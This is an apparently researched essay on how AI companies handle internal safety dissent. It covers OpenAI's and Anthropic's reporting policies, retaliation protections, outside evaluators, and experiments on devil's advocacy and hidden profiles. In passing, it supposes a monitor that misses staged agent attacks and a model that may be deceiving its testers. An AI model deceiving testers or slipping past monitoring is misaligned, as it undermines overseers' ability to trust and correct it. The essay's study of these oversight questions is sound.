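The danger that a channel will absorb dissent is greatest when employees must use it and can't go anywhere else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's directive avoids this by stating that employees keep their right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress, whether or not they file a differing professional opinion. It also requires employees whose opinion is rejected to carry out the resulting tasks, so an engineer who still thinks a reactor is unsafe may have to help keep it running while Congress considers the complaint.

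## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels work

OpenAI and Anthropic also have written procedures for raising concerns, but as private companies they can change these at any time. OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026. The policy covers almost any concern about the company's technology but commits OpenAI to very little in reply. Anthropic published a noncompliance policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, but Anthropic has promised to investigate those and report them to its board. These appear to be the latest versions of both policies, although Anthropic has amended the framework four times since February.

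### How OpenAI handles a report

Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, can take a concern to the company's Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance manages the line and can send questions to anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

The older policy (OpenAI, 2024) defined a report about AI safety as one that alleged a violation of the law or company policy. The current policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, and its examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak monitoring and new risks from a more capable model. This is a big improvement, because much safety dissent doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

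However, OpenAI handles the two kinds of report quite differently. A misconduct complaint goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of its security teams. It may inform the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
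3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR, then settles the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who complained gets an update within 30 days of the report.

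OpenAI sets no timetable for reviewing an AI safety concern and states that the review is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults subject-matter experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can end the review. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which advises senior leaders on safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to say when the review is over but does not promise to give reasons.

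At OpenAI, Compliance reviews how executives reached a decision, not whether they were right. This is useful when bad news hasn't reached the people deciding. Before Challenger's launch, for example, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected, and anyone who checked what he knew would have discovered this. The review is much less useful when executives have heard an objection and rejected it for a bad reason. Limiting the review to process is defensible, since a compliance officer probably can't judge whether a model is safe. But somebody who can judge it should then have to answer the objection, and OpenAI's policy doesn't assign anyone to do so.

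### How Anthropic handles a report

On its transparency page, Anthropic lists three channels for concerns about AI safety. Staff can use an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Only the channel for violations has detailed public rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, described them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It called the policy partial because Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. In December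 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that staff must have a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate each report promptly, document what it finds and fix any problem it confirms. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

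The Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting jobs. The officer proposes changes to the framework, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models under it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules may therefore have to complain to the person who approved it. When AIWI wrote in 2025, complaints about the officer's behavior went to Anthropic's president. At least one recipient of those complaints must now be a board member, which is better. But an employee may not realize that a complaint about a release is also a complaint about the officer who approved it.

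According to Anthropic's update log, the February revision also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the framework. This is useful for someone who is unsure of the rules and doesn't want to accuse a colleague. But Anthropic's duties under the framework to investigate, keep a record and inform the board apply to reports. An employee who asks a question and gets an unconvincing answer should probably file a report as well, or the board may never hear about it.

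Anthropic has also committed to having a third party check about once a year whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewer could find out whether Anthropic investigated and documented each report, but the review does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

### An engineer who thinks the monitoring is too weak

Suppose an engineer works on the software that monitors a company's AI agents for dangerous behavior. In her latest test, the software missed three of 20 staged attacks. The company plans to launch a new model in ten days, and no written rule sets a minimum score. She wants to delay the launch, but her manager has heard her out and disagrees.

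At OpenAI, her concern clearly fits the policy, which lists weak monitoring as an example. She can take it to Compliance at any time without alleging wrongdoing. Compliance would ask whether the people approving the launch know about the three missed attacks. If they don't, it should make sure they find out. If they do, it can conclude that the right people are making a business decision and close the review.

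Raising a concern does not pause anything, so the launch would go ahead during the review unless someone with authority over it decided to wait. OpenAI would have to tell her when the review ended, but that could be after the launch. She could not appeal the result. AIWI also found no way for an employee in her position to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, so whether the board hears about the problem depends on Compliance or senior leaders.

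At Anthropic, she would first have to find a commitment that the launch might break. The most likely place is the company's latest Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to describe its models' dangers and its safeguards against them. It has promised either to keep its practices in line with those descriptions or to track and report noteworthy changes. So if the last report described stronger monitoring than the launch would have, she could ask informally whether the launch would break the framework. The answer might well be no, as long as Anthropic disclosed the change later.

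Anthropic's noncompliance channel is no use to an employee who can't find a broken commitment, but she can still post in the general forum. Anthropic says staff can raise concerns there without fear of retaliation. It has not published who must respond, by when, or how to appeal. It may have other internal rules that would help her, but outsiders can't tell.

She might do better to object through the Risk Report. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on each draft, especially on weak methods and missing evidence. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They must then share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Her objection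 could reach the directors this way even if nobody had broken a rule. However, Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for every launch, and the directors normally see the feedback only after the two executives have decided.

Anthropic sometimes justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger competitors already pose. As an important exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if that argument plays a major role. This is a sensible check on the argument about less careful rivals.

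In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not follow alone. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Its employees can report only noncompliance with commitments, so they can report less each time Anthropic turns a commitment into a goal. OpenAI's broader policy avoids this problem because staff can report weak monitoring even if the Preparedness Framework doesn't require anything better.

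The engineer would be better off with a system that combined OpenAI's broad definition of a concern with Anthropic's duty to investigate concerns and tell the board. She also needs an answer before the launch, which neither company promises.

### Retaliation and performance management

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly to include any adverse action against people because they used the policy, and any action meant to discourage them or others from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include demotion, reduced responsibilities, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. OpenAI counts a concern as being in good faith if employees reasonably believe it needs more attention, even if they turn out to be wrong.

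The definition ends with an exception: "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management." Some exception is necessary, or any employee could block a deserved bad review by filing a concern first. But managers who want to punish an objector will often do it through performance management. Read literally, the exception would cover a low rating, an improvement plan or a written comment that the person lacks judgment, even when meant as punishment.

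OpenAI presumably means only genuine performance management, and an investigator could reasonably read the policy that way. The policy could easily make this explicit by excluding "performance management that would have happened if the person had not raised a concern".

OpenAI's policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. The engineer in the example might refuse to sign off on the monitoring, but she has not alleged misconduct. The policy protects her for raising the concern, but it is unclear whether it would protect her for refusing.

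If she thinks her manager has punished her, she can file a retaliation complaint. Retaliation counts as misconduct, so this complaint gets an investigator and a 30-day update, which her original concern did not. OpenAI may also check on her 30 to 45 days after that investigation closes. That is early, because her manager may not write her next annual review for many months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looks for at least 12 months of monitoring after an investigation. In November 2025 it found none at any of the eight companies it assessed.

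In its framework, Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation but does not explain how it would distinguish retaliation from an ordinary bad review. AIWI noted that Anthropic's noncompliance policy describes internal reports as legally protected activity, and said it would try to clarify which law this relied on. The legal basis matters to employees because a company can withdraw a policy promise more easily than a statutory right.

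AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which suggest that 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, but that such people accounted for 95% of retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

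(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

The two figures probably describe different groups, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A large gap is also unsurprising, because a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about. The figures are still a good argument for keeping an anonymous line and for not assuming that the official channel is the safe one.

### Talking to an outside evaluator

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to an "outside authority" without telling the company first, and protects them when they do so in good faith. Its examples are regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and other government bodies, so a private evaluator such as METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, does not appear to qualify.

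Even reports to government testers may not be protected. OpenAI refers to agencies that enforce laws or are authorized by law to receive reports, while Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, mainly tests models. OpenAI may intend to include such testers, since the Future of Life Institute gave it full marks in November 2025 for protecting reports to bodies of this kind.

The policy's European appendix is slightly broader. It notes that EU law may protect someone who goes public, including to the press or a civil society group, if an official channel failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. This protection might cover a disclosure to a nonprofit evaluator in an emergency, but not an ordinary conversation about weak monitoring.

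OpenAI classes unauthorized disclosure to third parties and unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. An employee who contacts an evaluator without permission could therefore face discipline under the same policy that encourages people to speak up. This gap became important in October 2026, during the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

Between September and November 2026, both companies made it easier for evaluators to talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators working inside the company would be able to "speak directly to employees". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, includes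 a protocol on discussions with employees.

Permission to talk is valuable, but it doesn't protect an employee afterwards. Suppose METR asks the engineer whether the monitoring is good enough, and she says no. She has followed the rules, so the company has no grounds to accuse her of leaking, but her manager might still resent the answer and give her a worse review. OpenAI's ban on discouraging people from raising concerns arguably covers this, but she would have to argue that after the bad review. Both companies could fix this by adding one sentence stating that a truthful answer to an approved evaluator counts as a protected report.

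Evaluators may also be able to use Anthropic's channel. According to AIWI, the policy appears to cover research partners and evaluation organizations, though AIWI wanted to confirm the exact scope. If so, someone at METR who noticed a breach of the framework could report it to Anthropic, but this does not settle what an employee may tell the evaluator.

### How outside groups rate the policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, academics and legal experts. It asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies so that employees and outsiders could find weaknesses before anyone had to rely on the policies. The EU's code of practice for AI gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture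 Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company, which it does not name, nevertheless sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That credit is a little generous, since California's law on reporting AI risks took effect two weeks after Anthropic published.

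AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the 2024 version, and it judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so they may not have led to these changes.

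In an assessment it called preliminary, AIWI counted the new deadlines among the three critical improvements. That is too favorable. AIWI did not mention that OpenAI lists the deadlines only under misconduct, so they do not help an employee whose concern is purely about safety.

AIWI also found that the policy still has no appeal process and doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from executives and the legal department. It describes no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders and no regular reports to the board about how the channel is working. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down, but an employee deciding whether to report a senior executive can't count on unwritten practices.

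The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI revised its own. Its scores for the American companies, out of 10, were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
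| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored between 0 and 0.5 overall.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. These companies scored fairly well on giving people somewhere to report and promising not to punish them for it, but badly on what happens after a report. No company got any points for an appeal process or for measuring whether its system worked.

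Some of the scores are out of date. OpenAI received no points for acknowledging reports within a week, but it now aims to acknowledge misconduct complaints within two business days. Other scores are hard to check because they rely on more than published documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had no public policy at the time but described its protections in a survey. Google DeepMind had the highest overall score even though outsiders could not read its full policy.

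In late January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had said that some companies had released fragments of theirs. That may partly explain why the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 8 out of 10 for how easily the people covered by its policy could find it. Employees of these companies may have good protection, but an applicant choosing between job offers can't compare that protection with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

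### What the companies have not published

A good policy is only weak evidence of good treatment. Nine months after AIWI praised OpenAI's new policy, AIWI's co-leader Karl Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers exposed the dangers of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. The two opinions are consistent, since a policy can be the best in the industry and still fail to protect people, or fail to convince them that it will.

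Figures on how people use these channels would help show whether they work, but neither company appears to publish them regularly. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally shared some usage information as part of a review with METR. AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their policies and results. By December 2025, none of the leading AI companies had reached its higher level, which requires publishing outcomes.

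Both companies should already have most of the numbers on how their reporting channels are used. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks every concern, and Anthropic has to brief its board each quarter. When publishing these numbers, they could combine a year or two of reports to avoid identifying anyone. The share of people who report anonymously would be a rough measure of trust, particularly if it changed after a well-known dismissal. For OpenAI, the most useful figures would be how many safety concerns reached the Safety and Security Committee, and how many people got an answer before the launch they were worried about.

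## Assigned devil's advocates compared with real dissenters

A reporting channel is useful only if somebody is willing to report, so a company might appoint a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they believe. This is attractive because colleagues have little reason to doubt the loyalty of someone who criticizes a launch on the boss's instructions. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the view and whose colleagues know it. If assigned criticism worked as well as authentic dissent, companies would have less need to protect real objectors.

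### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It abolished the traditional post in 1983, according to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), by the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. It decided that his argument was irrelevant, but it had at least heard from someone who believed the case he was making.

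In business, a devil's advocate attacks a plan without having to offer another one. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also presents a counterproposal, and the group debates the two. Suppose a company plans to release a model to everyone. A devil's advocate might argue that the safety tests were too short. A critic using dialectical inquiry might propose releasing the model to 500 trusted users first, and explain what would have to be true for that plan to be better.

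Researchers have often compared both techniques with an "expert" approach, in which a group gets a recommendation but no organized criticism of it. Charles Schwenk pooled the results of these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The direction of this result is more useful than its size, because a company can't use an average over laboratory exercises to predict how much its own release decisions would improve.

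Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

Evidence from real organizations is less clear. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counts 52 studies of these techniques in the 50 years after a well-known 1969 paper on dialectical inquiry. The experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and the field studies used working managers. A company that tries a technique and does well might have done well without it.

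Fjermestad points out that the experiments, unlike the field studies, did not involve leaders. This is a serious gap because leaders can discourage dissent, as Starliner's managers did.

### The same arguments from a believer and a role-player

These comparisons mostly test whether assigned criticism is better than none. Nemeth had doubted the technique for years. She and her colleagues at Berkeley compared it with real disagreement in two experiments, both published in 2001.

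In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. The researchers had chosen a case in which everyone would favor a low award, and all the participants did, naming less than $150,000. But the messages that each participant saw from the others were scripted. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third, "person B", did one of three things:

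- agreed as well;
- argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion;
- made exactly the same arguments after the experimenter had openly asked B to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most original thoughts, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position, and seemed to have used the exercise to convince themselves that they had been right.

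One possible explanation was that participants doubted whether the advocate believed the arguments. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), using a management problem that groups discussed over eight rounds. The dissenter, who was working with the researchers, typed the same scripted comments every time. In one condition the dissenter was sincere. In the others the dissenter was an assigned advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the arguments, or known to match them.

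Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. What they knew about the advocate's opinion made no difference. Even when they knew that the advocate agreed with the script, the advocate had less effect than someone who objected without being asked.

Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't persuade a role-player to change position and don't see anyone taking the risk of disagreeing. In an interview with Schlitz for *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compared meeting a person who really disagrees to "a smack on the head".

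A manager who thanks a worried engineer for "playing devil's advocate" may mean it kindly, but the label could make colleagues take the worry less seriously. For the same reason, it would probably be a mistake to give a real objector the official role of devil's advocate.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports Nemeth's main finding with an experiment on 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, who worked in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A member who really preferred a different option reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

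Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people made better decisions. Someone can consider both sides of a case more evenly, or list more solutions, and still choose badly. Testing decision quality requires a problem with a right answer.

### Facts that only one person knows

People in an organization often hold different pieces of the information they need for a decision, as the FAA's staff did when Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Psychologists study this problem with an exercise called a hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The facts any one member holds favor a poor choice, and the best choice becomes clear only when the members combine what they know.

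This example uses numbers from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Three managers are choosing between Avery and Blake for head of safety testing. All three know Avery's three weaknesses and Blake's three strengths. Each also knows two of Avery's strengths and two of Blake's weaknesses that the others don't.

| | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| What each manager knows | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
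| What the three know together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

If the managers vote immediately, Blake will probably win 3–0, although Avery is clearly better. A discussion could correct this, but a fact that three people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows. Suppose each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. The chance that somebody mentions a shared fact is then

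1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

compared with 30% for an unshared one. On average, the managers will hear about 1.8 of Avery's six strengths and 2.0 of Avery's three weaknesses. For Blake they will hear about 2.0 strengths and 1.8 weaknesses. So after an honest discussion, Blake still looks slightly better. In practice the bias is likely to be worse, because people tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

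Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed that groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had twice as many good points as either rival. When every member had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did, even though each group still had all the facts between them and the researchers had warned members that others might know things they didn't.

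Discussion sometimes made students more likely to prefer a weaker candidate. In groups whose members' facts all favored the same weaker candidate, 61% of students preferred that candidate before the discussion and 75% did afterwards.

Other researchers have repeated the basic result many times. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among their members, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Professionals have a similar problem. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The physicians were more likely to mention facts they all had, and mentioned them earlier.

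### What disagreement did in 135 groups

Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favored one weaker candidate and the other two members facts that favored another. Only 12% of these groups found the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose members all had facts favoring the same candidate. The difference could have been chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

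Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea again with 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In all but one condition, the researchers divided the facts among the students so that each of them saw the best candidate as slightly worse than the others.

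The students first studied their facts and chose a candidate alone. The researchers then put them into groups according to what they had chosen, so anyone who disagreed really did disagree. The groups' success depended heavily on who was in them:

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
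| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another wrong one | 28% |
| All three preferred different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the best one | 65% |
| All three preferred different candidates, one of them the best | 59% |

Dissenters helped most when they were right, but they also helped when they were wrong. Of the groups in which nobody preferred the best candidate, 12 of the 46 whose members disagreed still found that candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. Whether one person disagreed or all three did made almost no difference.

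The researchers' videotapes suggest that this happens because people who have to defend a choice bring out more of what they know, and some of it turns out to support a candidate nobody had preferred. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, the members told each other their choice, found that it was the same and finished without discussing any facts.

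The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain than the benefit of a correct one. If mistaken dissent had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time. About three-quarters of the groups with only mistaken dissent also failed to choose the best candidate. In an earlier experiment, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues found that groups with a single dissenter paid more attention to unshared facts (*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, 2001). However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that only 5% of those groups chose the best candidate. Half of the groups in which all three members disagreed chose the best candidate, but with only three candidates, one member of each of these groups must have preferred the best one from the start.

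The 2006 experiment also suggests why Stasser and Titus found no benefit in 1985. They gave people conflicting facts to make them disagree, but many did not form the intended opinions. By a later estimate, at most 15 of their 57 groups had the planned pattern of preferences. The 2006 researchers avoided this problem by asking people what they preferred before forming the groups.

If mistaken dissent helps, a company shouldn't judge an objector only by whether the objection was correct. Suppose a researcher thinks a strange test result means that a model is deceiving its testers. Colleagues trying to prove her wrong might find that the monitoring software has been losing data. She would have been wrong about the model, but her objection would still have helped the company find a real problem.

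### When an assigned advocate helps

Devil's advocates have also done fairly well on hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. It compared assigned dissent with free discussion, not with sincere dissent, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth. Waddell and colleagues cautioned that the benefit might shrink when the best choice is harder to discover.

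The groups with an advocate also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction and ill feeling. The researchers warned that this could make the chosen solution harder to carry out, and recommended the technique only for teams already used to arguing constructively. So assigning the role does not reliably prevent the bad feeling that makes managers wary of real dissent.

A devil's advocate may be most useful in a group that also has a real dissenter. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that had to decide repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives. The common tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This may be because a formal round of criticism gives a real dissenter an opening to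 speak. A company that already has unhappy safety researchers might get more from appointing a devil's advocate than one where everyone agrees.

### What the experiments leave out

The students in the 2006 experiment earned nine euros for about 100 minutes' work. None of them could lose a job by disagreeing or profit if the group hired the wrong pilot. They also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their task was to find that person. In a release decision, some of the people involved own shares in the company, and they may all disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

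Hidden-profile experiments are also designed so that the group's first choice is wrong. This helps researchers study how groups correct mistakes, but it makes disagreement look more useful than it would in ordinary work. If a team's first opinion is usually right, dissent will often take up time without improving the decision, and may occasionally lead the team to abandon a good one. These experiments can't show how often that happens.

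Another limitation is that the students in 2006 had to rely on memory, because they had to give back their fact sheets before the discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list overloaded memory among the reasons that groups fail at these tasks. A release committee can read the test reports during the meeting, which should help, but only if someone has put the important result in a report and the others have read it.

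Real dissent also has drawbacks that would mostly not show up in a short laboratory experiment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that it tends to lengthen discussions and weaken a group's cohesion, and can lead people to withdraw from the task or the group. Dissent also helps a group only if people voice it. The researchers put each dissenter in a group of three and told everyone to find the right answer, which made speaking up much easier than it is in most companies.

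Dissent is difficult partly because of how leaders react to it. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin in which teams of four students worked on a supply-chain problem. Leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that their preferred approach might have problems, even when the criticism pointed to a better one. A dissenter can therefore improve a decision and still be worse off for it, much like the unpopular dissenters in Schachter's clubs.

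There is little recent evidence from real workplaces. No AI company appears to have published a comparison of release decisions made with and without an assigned devil's advocate. A company could run one with fairly little effort by randomly assigning devil's advocates to some of its smaller decisions, then having outsiders review all of those decisions a few months later.

### AI systems in the role

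Much of the newest research gives the role of devil's advocate to an AI system, partly because people are often bad at it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people assigned to the role struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their criticism can be superficial. It also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions.

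Researchers can design an AI critic to address the hidden-profile problem directly. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), researchers instruct the system to identify the group's favorite applicant and then argue for a rival in no more than 75 words, without revealing which facts are private. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines groups in which some members have more power than others. It aims to help people who keep quiet for fear of exclusion, since an AI system can raise an unpopular point without risking a career.

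Replacing the meeting with a committee of AI agents won't solve the problem by itself. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested groups of agents on hidden profiles, which are tasks where each member has only some of the facts. The groups often failed at tasks that a single agent could solve when it had all the facts. Newer models may do better, but agents that each see only part of the evidence still have to share it.

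An AI critic has the same weakness Nemeth found in human role-players, because everyone knows someone told it to object. And if an AI company is trying to decide whether a new model is honest, it can't safely rely on that model to argue against its own release.

### Getting the case written down

The most convincing use of assigned dissent is a writing task. Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then have to answer questions about it. Nemeth, a critic of role-playing, thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. She gave no figures on whether the practice improved the firm's returns, so it is only an example. But writing for days requires more thought than improvising objections for ten minutes, and staff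 can reread the memo if the decision goes badly.

An AI company could require a memo like this before every major release, and a written answer from the person who approves the release. This would have been useful at Boeing, where nobody had to set out the whole case against MCAS in one place. It would also help when a team honestly agrees and nobody has thought much about the alternatives.

Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that assigned devil's advocates have little to gain by pressing their case, so the exercise can become a formality. It recommends giving people roles based on what they know instead. In a hiring decision, for example, each manager could report everything they knew about both candidates before anyone stated a preference. At an AI company, the people who ran the cyberattack tests could do the same, followed by those who built the monitoring. A permanent red team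 might be better at finding weaknesses, but its members are also paid by the company to look for them.

Executives can't tell from an assigned critic's memo, however good it is, whether anyone believes its objections, because the critic would write objections to a safe model as well as to a dangerous one. If half the safety team privately thinks a release is reckless, executives need to know that, and they may never find out if the company treats the memo as the opposing view.

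A better way to find out is to ask people before they hear the group's opinion, as the 2006 experimenters did. A few days before the meeting, each reviewer could privately answer "release" or "wait" with a sentence of explanation, and someone outside the project could report the totals. If everyone answers "release", the company can assign a person to write the opposing case. If four reviewers out of ten answer "wait", the company needs to hear from those four instead of assigning a devil's advocate, and to make sure that none of them suffers for answering honestly.

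## What makes red teams and outside evaluators independent

A company that wants more than a memo from an assigned critic can set up a red team, a group charged with attacking or challenging a plan or system in order to find its weaknesses. It can also bring in an outside evaluator, an organization it doesn't own, to test its models or review its safety claims. Companies tend to describe both as independent. That is hard to check as it stands, but it breaks down into six questions with factual answers:

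1. Who chooses the team's members and pays them?
2. Who decides what they examine?
3. What may they see, and whom may they talk to?
4. Who receives their findings?
5. May they publish, and who can cut or delay what they write?
6. Does anyone have to answer them?

A team can do well on some of these six criteria and badly on others. Boeing's authorized representatives could see a great deal, but Boeing paid them. A newspaper reporter doesn't depend on an AI company but can see almost nothing inside it. Meeting one criterion can also make another harder to meet, since a company that opens its files to outsiders will want a say over what they publish.

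### Red teams in the US government

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the US military's red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It counted teams that play an enemy, devil's advocates, and outsiders who offer general advice as red teams, and wanted the Pentagon to use all three more. One of its better examples was a Navy program that had spent decades looking for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines.

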